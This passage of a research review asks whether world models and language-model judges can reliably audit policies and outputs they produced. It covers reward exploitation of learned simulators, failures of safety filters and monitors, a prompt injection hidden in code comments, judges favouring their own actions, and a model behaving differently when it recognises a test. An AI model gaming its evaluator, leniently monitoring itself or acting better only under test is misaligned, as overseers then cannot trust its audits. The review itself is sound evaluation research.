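Another 1,000 recordings of the starting policy raised the success rate by 1.7 points, while 1,000 recordings of the trained policy raised it by 6.7. The starting policy rarely visits the situations that the trained policy has learned to reach, so more recordings of it do little to correct the simulator there. The same should apply to an audit, where a developer who tests a simulator against thousands of recordings from before training may learn very little about how well it judges the trained policy.

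These methods do produce policies that work better outside the learned simulator, even if the policies also learn to exploit its errors. Starting from a policy that had seen only one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success on four groups of LIBERO tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of LIBERO attempts reached 44.6%, and WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a learned simulator without updating it, reached 50.9%. On physical robots, with 30 trials per task, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a precise arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one.

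Updating the simulator also gives the developer a chance to audit it, because the update requires running the newly trained policy in the real environment. Before adding those runs to the training data, the developer could compare their success rate with the simulator's prediction, which would measure the gap with almost no extra work. Once the simulator has learned from the runs, they are no longer a fair test of it. Other methods try to limit the damage without new recordings. HaWMPO, for example, gives less weight to rewards from runs that appear to be hallucinated.

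### A short run with almost no gap

PrimeSim provides evidence that a simulator can correctly judge a policy trained inside it. Davies and colleagues trained a policy for 200 steps entirely inside the simulator and used LIBERO only for evaluation. The policy's success rate rose from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO, and from 60.1% to 71.9% by PrimeSim's estimate. That estimate was 1.6 points too low before training and 1.3 points too low afterwards, so almost all of the improvement it showed also appeared in LIBERO.

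If exploitation had been severe, PrimeSim's estimate would have been well above the LIBERO figure. Instead, the estimate was accurate for a policy trained inside the simulator. But the result covers only one policy and one group of tasks, and Davies and colleagues deliberately kept the training short. They have not yet tested PrimeSim for training physical robots, which they consider the most important gap in their evidence.

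It isn't clear why PrimeSim's estimate kept tracking the policy's actual performance when WoVR's first simulator drifted. Both systems build on the same public video generator, Wan2.2, but PrimeSim then learned from far more varied robot data, which may have left fewer errors for the policy to exploit. Starting skill probably doesn't explain the difference, because the policies began with similar success rates on the group of LIBERO tasks that both studies used (61.7% for PrimeSim and 63.6% for WoVR). The training schedules also differed, so this comparison can't establish whether the more varied data was the cause.

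### Longer tasks make the simulator more optimistic

All the tasks so far take only seconds. Zhou and colleagues also trained a robot to pack a phone, which takes about 700 control steps, or 70 seconds. The robot moves the base of a box into place, puts the phone in, turns the lid over, passes it to the other hand, and closes the box.

The simulator's predictions were compared with real recordings in two ways. In one, the simulator predicted the whole task from the first image. In the other, it started each stage from a real image taken at that point. When it predicted the whole task, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages, and objects drifted out of position and sometimes disappeared. The estimates that started from real images stayed much closer to the truth.

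The overestimate comes from small errors adding up, as one would expect from the simulation lemma. A policy that had learned to exploit the simulator can't have caused it, because the simulator was predicting the outcome of recorded actions. But a policy trained in the simulator can learn to exploit the overestimate. If the simulator counts the box as closed when the lid is in the wrong place, the policy is rewarded for a failure.

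Starting from real images during training seemed to help. The policy completed the whole task in 30% of 20 real trials before training in the simulator, 50% after training on whole imagined tasks with a single reward at the end, and 75% after practising each stage equally from real starting images. The last method also rewarded each stage separately, which may explain some of the gain. With only 20 trials per method, the difference between 50% and 75% could also be luck.

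One version of the training made the robot worse. This version also started from real images, but the robot practised each stage only as often as it would naturally reach it, so the last stage got the least practice. Success on the whole task fell to 20%. The robot completed the last stage in 4 of the 18 attempts that reached it, compared with 6 of 7 before training. Zhou and colleagues found this on the physical robot and don't say what the simulator would have predicted. An auditor would most want to see that prediction, because it would show whether the simulator can detect a policy that training inside it has damaged.

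### An experiment that would settle the question

Existing studies measure either how well a simulator ranks policies it didn't train, or how much policies improve when they train inside it. WoVR's curves and PrimeSim's before-and-after figures begin to connect the two. A full answer would require measuring the simulator's error on the same policies throughout a long training run.

A researcher could train a policy in a frozen simulator and save six copies along the way, the last well after the simulated score has stopped rising quickly. Each copy would run from the same set of starting positions in the simulator and on a physical robot, and graders who didn't know which copy they were watching would mark the real attempts. If the simulator overestimated every copy's performance by about the same amount, the shared model would have passed a hard test as an auditor. If the overestimate grew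 with training, the results would show how long a policy can train in the simulator before its scores there become unreliable.

The experiment would need a comparison group, because a simulator might misjudge highly skilled policies for reasons other than exploitation. The second simulator in the PrimeSim study underrated the best policies even though they had never trained inside it. The researcher could train the comparison policies on demonstrations alone, to similar levels of real success. If the simulator overestimated the policies trained inside it more than the comparison policies, that would suggest the training was the cause.

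A second simulator, kept out of training, should grade all the same policies. If only the first simulator's overestimate grew, that would be direct evidence for using a separate auditor. If both overestimates grew together, the two simulators would share the errors that the policies had learned to exploit. The test would be better if the two simulators were built on different video models. PrimeSim, WoVR and WoVR+ all build on Wan2.2, while World-VLA-Loop builds on Cosmos-Predict 2.

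The main constraint is robot time. Measuring a success rate of about 70% to within five points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 real trials. Six copies of one policy would need about 1,900, somewhat more than the whole Veo study, and the comparison group and repeat training runs would multiply that. Using LIBERO in place of the robot would take far less time. Davies and colleagues have released PrimeSim's weights and training code, so another team could extend their 200-step run and see whether the gap of one or two points holds.

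## Can a world model detect its own errors?

Real trials are expensive, and many only confirm what the world model already predicts correctly. If the model's uncertainty rose wherever its predictions were wrong, developers could train the policy to avoid those situations and reserve real trials for testing them. In a blind spot, the model is wrong but its uncertainty stays low, so developers need to know how many of its errors are blind spots.

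### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the model has seen too little data (*epistemic* uncertainty). Suppose the cup company records 200 rim pinches, and the cup slips in half of them. A simulator trained on those recordings should predict a slip half the time. That rate is right for the grip, although the simulator can't predict whether the next cup will slip, and more recordings won't change that. Training in this simulator would discourage the rim pinch without any special penalty, because the pinch would earn points only half the time.

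The company's actual simulator lacks the data to learn that the cup can slip. Developers usually measure this kind of uncertainty with *ensemble disagreement*. They train several copies of a model on the same recordings, starting each from different random settings and showing it the examples in a different order. They then give every copy the same situation and action and measure how far apart the predictions are. The copies learn to make similar predictions where recordings are plentiful, but fill the gaps differently where there are few. If an outcome is random but well recorded, the copies agree because they learn the same odds.

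### Penalising the unknown

Two methods from 2020 shaped later work on this idea. Both were designed for *offline* training, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and nobody collects more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

penalised reward = *r* − *λu*

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *u* is the model's estimated error for that situation and action, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that if *u* is never smaller than the model's true error, and *λ* is large enough, a policy's total penalised reward in the model is no higher than its total real-world reward. A simulator that met these conditions could safely audit the policy it had trained, because its score would never be too high.

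The proof adds up the errors along a simulated run. At each step, the model may move the policy to a better state than the real world would have. The gain from this can't exceed the model's error at that step multiplied by the highest possible total future reward. Subtracting at least that much at every step therefore cancels any gain the errors could have produced.

For example, suppose a policy earns between 0 and 1 point per step and the effective horizon is 10 steps, so the highest possible total is 10 points. The required *λ* is 9. For the rim pinch, the simulator puts half of the probability in the wrong place, so *u* must be at least 0.5 and the penalty at least 4.5 points. If *u* is only 0.01, the penalty is 0.09 points and the guarantee no longer holds.

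Nobody knows the true error, so MOPO uses an estimate, *u*. Each network in an ensemble predicts a range of possible next states, and *u* is the widest of these ranges. It doesn't measure disagreement between the networks, because it never compares their predictions, and it also penalises ordinary randomness. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that *u* has no theoretical guarantee, but in their tests MOPO beat a similar method without the penalty in 11 of 12 benchmark settings. In the other setting, the penalty seems to have hurt, as MOPO scored 23.7 against 56.0 without it.

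*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It divides all combinations of situation and action into known and unknown. When a simulated policy tries an unknown combination, the run jumps to a *halt state*, where the policy gets the lowest possible reward from then on, so it learns to stay where the model is reliable.

In theory, a combination counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a limit *α*. The simulator can then overstate a policy's real score by at most 2*γα*/(1 − *γ*)², if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and simulated runs start from realistic situations. With *α* at 1% and an effective horizon of 10 steps, this bound is 1.8 points. With a horizon of 100 steps, the bound is 198 points, which is useless because all possible totals lie between −100 and 100.

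MOReL trains four models and treats a combination of state and action as known if no two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. Kidambi and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and hopping robots. When they trained policies in a learned model without the halt state, real performance could collapse after a few hundred training steps. With the halt state, a policy's score in the model followed its real score closely and never rose far above it.

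This is some of the best evidence that a model can audit a policy trained inside it, but the conditions were favourable. The models used exact joint positions and speeds, which are much easier to predict than camera images, and a conventional physics simulator stood in for the real world.

### Why five simulators can agree on the same mistake

Suppose the cup company trains an ensemble of five simulators on its recordings. It threw out the failed lifts, so the cup stays in place in all 20 of the recorded rim pinches. The invented figures below show what the ensemble might predict.

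| Grip | Recordings | Chance of success predicted by the five simulators | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip around the side | Thousands, all successful | 99% to 100% | 99% |
| Fingers spread inside the cup | None | 15% to 95% | 30% |
| Light pinch of the rim | 20, all successful | 99% to 100% | 50% |

The ensemble correctly flags the grip inside the cup but misses the rim pinch, which gets the same clean result as the firm grip. All five simulators share some error from the recordings, and each adds some of its own from its random start. Disagreement between the simulators measures only the error they don't share. For the rim pinch, the shared error is about 50 percentage points and the individual errors are less than one.

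Training 50 simulators instead of five would not help. Giving each one a different random selection of the recordings would not help either, because no selection contains a slip. MOReL would classify the rim pinch as known, and a penalty based on disagreement would be close to zero.

Such a penalty could even push the policy towards the rim pinch. It penalizes unfamiliar grips, including any that are fast and safe, and leaves the rim pinch as the quickest grip without a penalty. Training then selects for errors that the ensemble makes confidently.

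### From joint positions to camera images

Later researchers applied disagreement to world models that learn from images. Many of these are Dreamer models, which compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that state will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement still gives a useful warning in these models. They took 50-step imagined runs from four simulated control tasks, carried out the same actions in the physics simulator, and compared the results.

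When a run started from an unusual state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the real error stayed high. The imagined runs appeared to drift back towards situations common in the training data, where the ensemble members agree. The model also systematically overestimated rewards. In the cup example, an odd grip might cause brief disagreement before the simulated scene turned into an ordinary successful lift. Berger and colleagues inferred the drift partly by looking at plotted runs, and they describe that part as an observation rather than a firm finding.

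In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues use disagreement both to guide exploration and to discard unreliable imagined runs from a Dreamer-type model. Their filter discards a run only if disagreement is unusually high for a large enough share of its steps, because a short rise may be a sign of useful exploration. If Berger and colleagues are right, a short rise may also be the only sign that the rest of the run is wrong, so a filter like this could keep runs it should discard.

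In simulated highway driving, this method earned 476 reward points, compared with 375 for the standard Dreamer agent. The car drove 28% further, but its crash intensity was also 25% higher, so it was not clearly safer per metre.

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model on recordings from 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where training data was sparse. They developed three warning signals that need no labelled examples. The first turns a predicted latent state into an image and back, and measures how much the state changes. The second measures how unstable a prediction is while the model is generating it, and the third measures how much repeated predictions differ. On 9,000 sequences kept out of training, all three signals rose with the actual error.

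Hansen and Wang also used the signals to decide what to record next, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 real runs per environment. This may be the best use of such signals, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary recording. However, the 9,000 sequences came from the same collection of tasks as the training data. None came from policies that had trained inside the model and might have learned to exploit it.

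*MEND* (2026) adds a repair step that finds suspicious patches of a predicted scene and moves them towards more plausible values. This could fix a cup that melts into the table. It would probably not correct a prediction that a cup pinched by its rim is held securely in the air, because that scene looks plausible.

### Scoring the simulator's videos

Developers can also train a separate model to recognise the world model's mistakes. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded robot actions in a video world model and compared each generated clip with the real recording. They scored the match on depth, movement, scene similarity and image quality, then combined these into a hallucination score from 0 to 1. A second network learned to predict this score from the generated clip and the robot's actions, so it could work during training, when there is no real recording to compare.

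During training, the predicted score *H* reduces the reward *R*:

adjusted reward = (1 − *αH*) · *R*

In the main comparison *α* was 0.3, so a success in a clip with a score of 0.5 earned 85% of the usual reward, and a success in a clip with the worst possible score earned 70%.

Average success on three groups of simulated tasks rose from 48.7% before training in the world model to 63.7% afterwards. The same training without the hallucination score reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from the training itself. Adding the score raised success by 8.0 points on one group of tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third. On a physical robot, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR, the earlier method it builds on, and 27 for the starting policy, which had learned only from demonstrations. The differences between these robot results are small and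 could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also tested the scoring network on 50 clips that people had labelled, 18 of them as hallucinated. When a hallucinated clip was paired with one that wasn't, the network gave the hallucinated clip the higher score 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality identified the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so a sharp picture is little evidence that the events in it are right.

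The scoring network learns from comparisons with reality, which gives it information an ensemble lacks. If the company kept its failed lifts and replayed them in the simulator, the network could learn that the simulator is wrong when it shows a rim-pinched cup staying put. If the company kept only successful lifts, the simulator would look accurate on every rim pinch and the network would learn nothing about slips. Chen and colleagues used both successful and failed runs.

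### Filters that block unsafe actions

World models can also protect a robot while it works. A *safety filter* checks each action that a policy proposes and substitutes a safer one if it predicts trouble. In approximate model-based shielding, an agent learns in a world model, which then simulates the agent's proposed actions a short way ahead. If a safety violation looks too likely, a backup policy takes over. SafeDreamer builds predicted safety costs into an agent's training or planning in its world model. Wang and colleagues list it in their safety survey as a representative defence.

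A *latent safety filter* works with the compressed states of a Dreamer-type world model. Developers train a classifier on recordings labelled safe or failed. They then use runs generated by the world model to train a backup policy and a *safety value*, which estimates how close to failure the robot will come from a given state even if it acts as safely as possible. When the robot proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state. If the safety value of that state is too low, the backup policy acts instead.

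The same world model trains the backup policy and the safety value, and makes the predictions that the filter checks. If the model underestimates a hazard, the filter may intervene too late.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, used a simulated car to show how safety filters can miss a world model's errors. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives over normal ground, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. In their example, all three existing safety filters they tested let the car hit an obstacle. One of them, UNISafe, treats high ensemble disagreement as a danger sign, but the disagreement stayed below the alarm level until the collision. Another, ACoFi, checks whether its safety values are consistent with each other, and they were, because it had learned them all from the same mistaken predictions.

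Cao and Bansal's own filter uses errors it can observe. After each step, it compares the state the world model predicted with the state inferred from the new camera image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and widens the radius if too many errors fall outside it. It searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to step in. When the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter rarely steps in. On the slippery patch, the errors jumped, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

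They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using 480 replays of recorded throws. When they fed the world model outdated camera images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing throws as theirs. In a separate simulated task with a similar disturbance, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the robot stuck because it treated so many states as unfamiliar.

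The new filter has a weak mathematical guarantee. With the settings used for the simulated arm, errors may fall outside the radius on up to about 30% of the steps in a long run. This limit holds with 95% probability, and only if new runs resemble those used for calibration. The guarantee covers only prediction errors, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method can't formally guarantee safety.

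The filter also works only if an error shows up before the damage is done. A car that starts to slide gives some warning, but a cup pinched by the rim may give none until it falls. And because the world model's encoder processes the camera image, a hazard that the encoder can't represent might be missing from both the predicted state and the observed one, in which case the filter would detect no error.

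### A penalty that raised collisions

An uncertainty penalty can make a robot less safe if the uncertain places and the dangerous places are different. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot crossing a 10-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot senses distances with 32 lidar beams. At each step, a planner uses a learned world model to score 50 action sequences, mainly by how close each would bring the robot to its goal, with an added penalty for risk. The table gives the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

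| Measure of risk | No penalty | Weight of 1 | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past crashes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Wang found almost no correlation between the model's uncertainty and the robot's closeness to an obstacle. Uncertainty was often high in open areas with little data. It tended to be low near moving obstacles, because an obstacle's path is easy to predict once the robot has seen it. The uncertainty penalty therefore steered the robot away from open space and into narrow gaps, where uncertainty was low but a collision was more likely.

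The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain than the benefit of the other measures. It amounts to 16 more collisions in 200 runs, and if the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Wang reused the same arena layouts, which could make the comparison more precise, but reports no test of this difference.

The planner's basic score also doesn't penalize collisions, so the experiment tests uncertainty as a replacement for a measure of danger. MOPO instead subtracts its uncertainty penalty from a reward that can already penalize crashes. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't observe everything and small changes can have sudden consequences, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere. The robot followed a planner, so the result doesn't show how a policy trained with the penalty would behave.

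### Which errors come with a warning

Disagreement is most useful for situations the recordings barely cover, especially at the first unfamiliar step of a simulated run. A trained scoring network can catch errors similar to those in its comparisons with real recordings. A filter that tracks prediction errors can catch a change that appears on camera while there is still time to act. All three could miss the rim pinch, because the recordings include the grip but not its failures, and the cup may slip without warning.

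Wang recommends that developers measure how much a warning signal misses by checking it against known outcomes before using it. The developer takes pairs of one dangerous and one safe case and counts how often the signal is higher for the dangerous one. Wang would reject a signal that gets fewer than 65% of pairs right. In the arena, model uncertainty got 60% right and the collision predictor got 97%.

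Whether a warning signal passes a check depends on which cases the developer uses. A signal that missed every slip could still pass on lifts from before training, because the cup company's arm rarely pinched the rim then. The company therefore has to check the signal on real lifts by the trained arm, so even a simulator with a good warning signal needs some real trials.

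## Can a language model judge its own outputs?

A robot's mistakes may show up only in real trials, but a language model can check a written answer by reading it again. That makes it a cheap auditor of its own work, provided it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability. They had a model write many answers to each question, used the same model to score them, and kept only the answers with good scores. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting gain in accuracy:

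gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right. When it judges those answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 67%, a gap of 27 points. If it also accepts 90% of the wrong ones, accuracy stays at 40% and the gap is zero.

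A large gap doesn't make the model a reliable auditor, because the 18 wrong answers that remain are ones it has already accepted.

### Sudoku and trivia

The gap should be largest where an answer is hard to find and easy to check. Song and colleagues gave models 288 sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid, which can be checked by confirming that no number repeats in a row, column or box. They also used 3,610 trivia questions, where a judge without references can check an answer only if it already knows the fact. The table shows results for three sizes of the open model Qwen-2. For trivia, it gives the result from the better of two filters.

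| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The largest model nearly tripled its sudoku accuracy, but only 25.8% of the solutions it kept were correct. The smaller models did not improve. Song and colleagues suspect that these models lack the reasoning needed to check a grid, so a task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular judge.

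When different models judged each other's answers, the gap was wider with a stronger judge. It narrowed when the writer was stronger, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. This is a problem for a developer auditing its most capable model, since the developer may have no stronger judge.

Later work qualifies the trivia result. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and most eventually learned to do both. The gap between confirming and producing a fact is therefore absent when a model has seen too little about the fact, appears as it sees more, and disappears once it knows the fact well.

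Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If its verdicts on different scores are independent, then when shown one right score and one wrong one, it would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

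The 88% may overstate how well a model can audit itself, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores themselves. A model auditing its own work has to reject the incorrect score that it found most plausible. Song and colleagues used the models' own answers, which may be one reason the gaps they found on trivia were so small.

A model can even be worse at judging answers than at producing them. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked a question, but as judges they accepted both the old answer and the new one. The commercial models showed a milder form of this with weekly music charts, where they were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. A model that accepts both old and new answers could give the current dose of a medicine when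 asked and still approve a report that recommends the old one. More reasoning time did not meaningfully change the commercial models' overall accuracy as judges.

### Mistakes in the model's own turn

A model may also know enough to catch a mistake but miss it because of where it appears. Chat software labels each part of a conversation as the user's turn or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in either the user's turn or the model's and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

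Tsui measures how much of a model's success at correcting errors in the user's turn disappears when the same errors are in its own turn. If a model corrects 60% of errors in the user's turn and 21% of the same errors in its own, the measure is 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop, because the models could fix the same errors when a user seemed to have made them.

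The likely cause is training data. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the measure by 89.3%. Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Models trained to reason at length showed little of the problem, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn. Developers can largely train this weakness away, and it probably affects current reasoning models much less.

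Planted errors are a special case, though. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and these are the errors they could have caught in their own output but didn't. Tsui cautions that the remaining errors are ambiguous, but missing knowledge is an obvious explanation for many of them.

### Leniency towards finished actions

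An auditor usually rates finished work rather than continuing a solution. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate the same action more favorably when it appears to be their own. The tests covered ten models and several kinds of work, including repairing software and handling confidential email.

The three conditions differed only in how the action was presented. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, it appeared in the model's own previous turn. In the third, the model produced and rated the action in a single turn.

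The project's own tests showed which software repairs worked, so the model's ratings could be checked by pairing a working repair with a failing one. When the model rated repairs in a new conversation, it gave the working repair the higher rating in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the repair was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the repair in the same turn. The ratings of failing repairs rose the most, and those are the repairs an auditor needs to catch.

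Some of the effects on safety judgments were larger. The researchers hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure software, an attack called prompt injection. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when it appeared to be the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when the question followed its own action in the same conversation. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

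Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Placing the action in the model's own turn did affect ratings, most strongly when the model had actually produced the action. More reasoning didn't reliably help, in contrast to Tsui's results on correcting errors.

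A developer could easily miss this bias when testing a monitor. When one model rated another's repairs in the same two self-attributing formats, it ranked 99% of pairs correctly. A developer who tested the monitor on a fixed set of other models' work would expect 99% accuracy in use but get 89% or 92%.

Khullar and colleagues note that simply copying the action into a new conversation largely avoids the problem. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes the same separation for reviewing written work, though it doesn't directly measure the bias that the new session is supposed to remove. Developers still have a reason to keep using the old conversation, because the model has already processed it and a follow-up question takes less computation. Khullar and colleagues caution that they used short, simple scenarios, so the size of the effect in long autonomous tasks is unknown.

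### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

A model can still recognise its own style in a new conversation. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries of news articles, and that better recognition was correlated with a stronger preference for its own text. Many researchers took this as evidence of *self-preference*, a model's bias towards its own outputs.

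A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used questions with known answers, so that preferring a right answer didn't count as bias. Judges still showed harmful self-preference, favouring their own wrong answers, especially on questions they had answered badly.

That still leaves two explanations. The judge may favour its own wrong answer because it wrote that answer, or because the question is too hard for it and it would have picked almost any plausible wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates these by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship can't be the reason.

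When four earlier lines of research were repeated with this control, on 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference went beyond the control. The results varied widely.

| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Difference from its vote for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
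| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

On one of the news datasets from the 2024 study, GPT-4 supported other models' worse summaries more than its own. The two large models in the last rows did prefer their own wrong answers, but those rows cover only 50 and 58 questions. For summaries and other tasks without a single right answer, the study used other language models to label the worse answer, so those labels may contain errors.

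The control makes these judges look less biased but no more accurate. When GPT-4's own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 still gave it nearly half its vote. A developer who blames self-preference might remove the author's name or disguise the writing style, and find that the judge still approves almost as many bad answers.

Evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the stricter control, and the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more.

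### Favouring a model trained on the judge's text

*Preference leakage* is a related bias, in which a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own text. Li and colleagues, whose scores for different degrees of relatedness appear in the first section, asked three judges to identify answers from the student models trained on the judges' text. The judges mostly did no better than guessing. A small text classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The students' answers therefore had recognisable features, which apparently influenced the judges even though they mostly couldn't identify the source.

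Hiding the author's name doesn't help when the text itself identifies the author. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the meaning. For GPT and Gemini, this cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, removing style reduced the score only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

Paraphrasing did worse in a test against human preferences. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student model's answer than wrongly favoured the other answer. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.7 after paraphrasing, and 15.6 when the judge reasoned before deciding. The largest reduction, to 7.3 points, came from adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples that gave evidence of its errors.

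The bias grew steadily as a larger share of the student's training data came from the judge, and no amount was clearly safe. It was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming, where several answers may be acceptable. Many safety judgments, such as whether a reply is manipulative, look more like writing and programming tasks.

### Bias and ignorance need different remedies

Hiding the source of an answer does not help a language model catch an error it has learned as fact. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe to take together, and it gives a patient this advice. If the same model reviews the answer in a new conversation, with the author's name removed and the style rewritten, it approves the answer because its training left it with the same error.

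A developer can estimate how much of a judge's failure comes from each source by showing it wrong answers in three ways. In this invented example, the judge accepts:

- 60% of its own wrong answers when they appear in its own turn
- 45% of the same answers in a new conversation
- 42% of other models' wrong answers to the same questions, also in a new conversation.

Presentation accounts for 15 percentage points and the judge's preference for its own answers for 3. The judge would still accept the remaining 42% of wrong answers even if the developer removed every trace of authorship. Some of these errors may come from carelessness, which a better prompt or more reasoning could fix. The rest come from missing or false knowledge, and to catch them the judge needs the relevant facts, a way to test the answer, or help from another judge that doesn't make the same mistakes.

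The test also has to use wrong answers that someone has identified without the judge's help. Finding such answers is easy for sudoku and for software with good tests, but much harder for the open-ended behaviour that safety audits examine.

### How Anthropic audits new Claude models

Anthropic uses language models extensively to audit new versions of Claude. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described one version as "mostly evaluated by Claude" (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*). In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary by an outside writer, explains the main behavioural test. People write about 1,150 scenarios, and an investigator model uses them to run 2,300 sessions with the model under test. The investigator can play the user, invent the results of the model's actions, and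 rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions, including honesty and safety.

The judge is separate from the model under test, so this design should avoid most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but not errors that the two models share. The investigator could make this worse by never probing behaviour that it doesn't recognise as a weakness.

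Anthropic also tests its models for self-preference by checking whether they rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, another summary of the April card, reports that the difference in ratings was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism.

This is a good result on a narrow question. The test changes what the judge is told about the author. Khullar and colleagues found that such statements barely affect ratings, even in models with a strong bias towards their own turn. To look for mistaken beliefs that the judge shares with the tested model, people would have to read a sample of the transcripts the judge passed and count the problems it missed.

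Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate sections on potential blind spots of the automated audit and on self-recognition bias. It also includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. Such a review might catch an overstated conclusion or a gap in the argument, but it is weak evidence against a shared mistake, for the same reason that the model in the medicine example would approve its own advice.

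The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic used an investigator with access to the model's internal activity, along with a judge, to score how aware Claude Mythos 5.2 was of being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and credits the company with acknowledging that awareness lowers its confidence in the results, but criticises the model's card for offering little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, even a perfect judge would be grading behaviour that users may not see.

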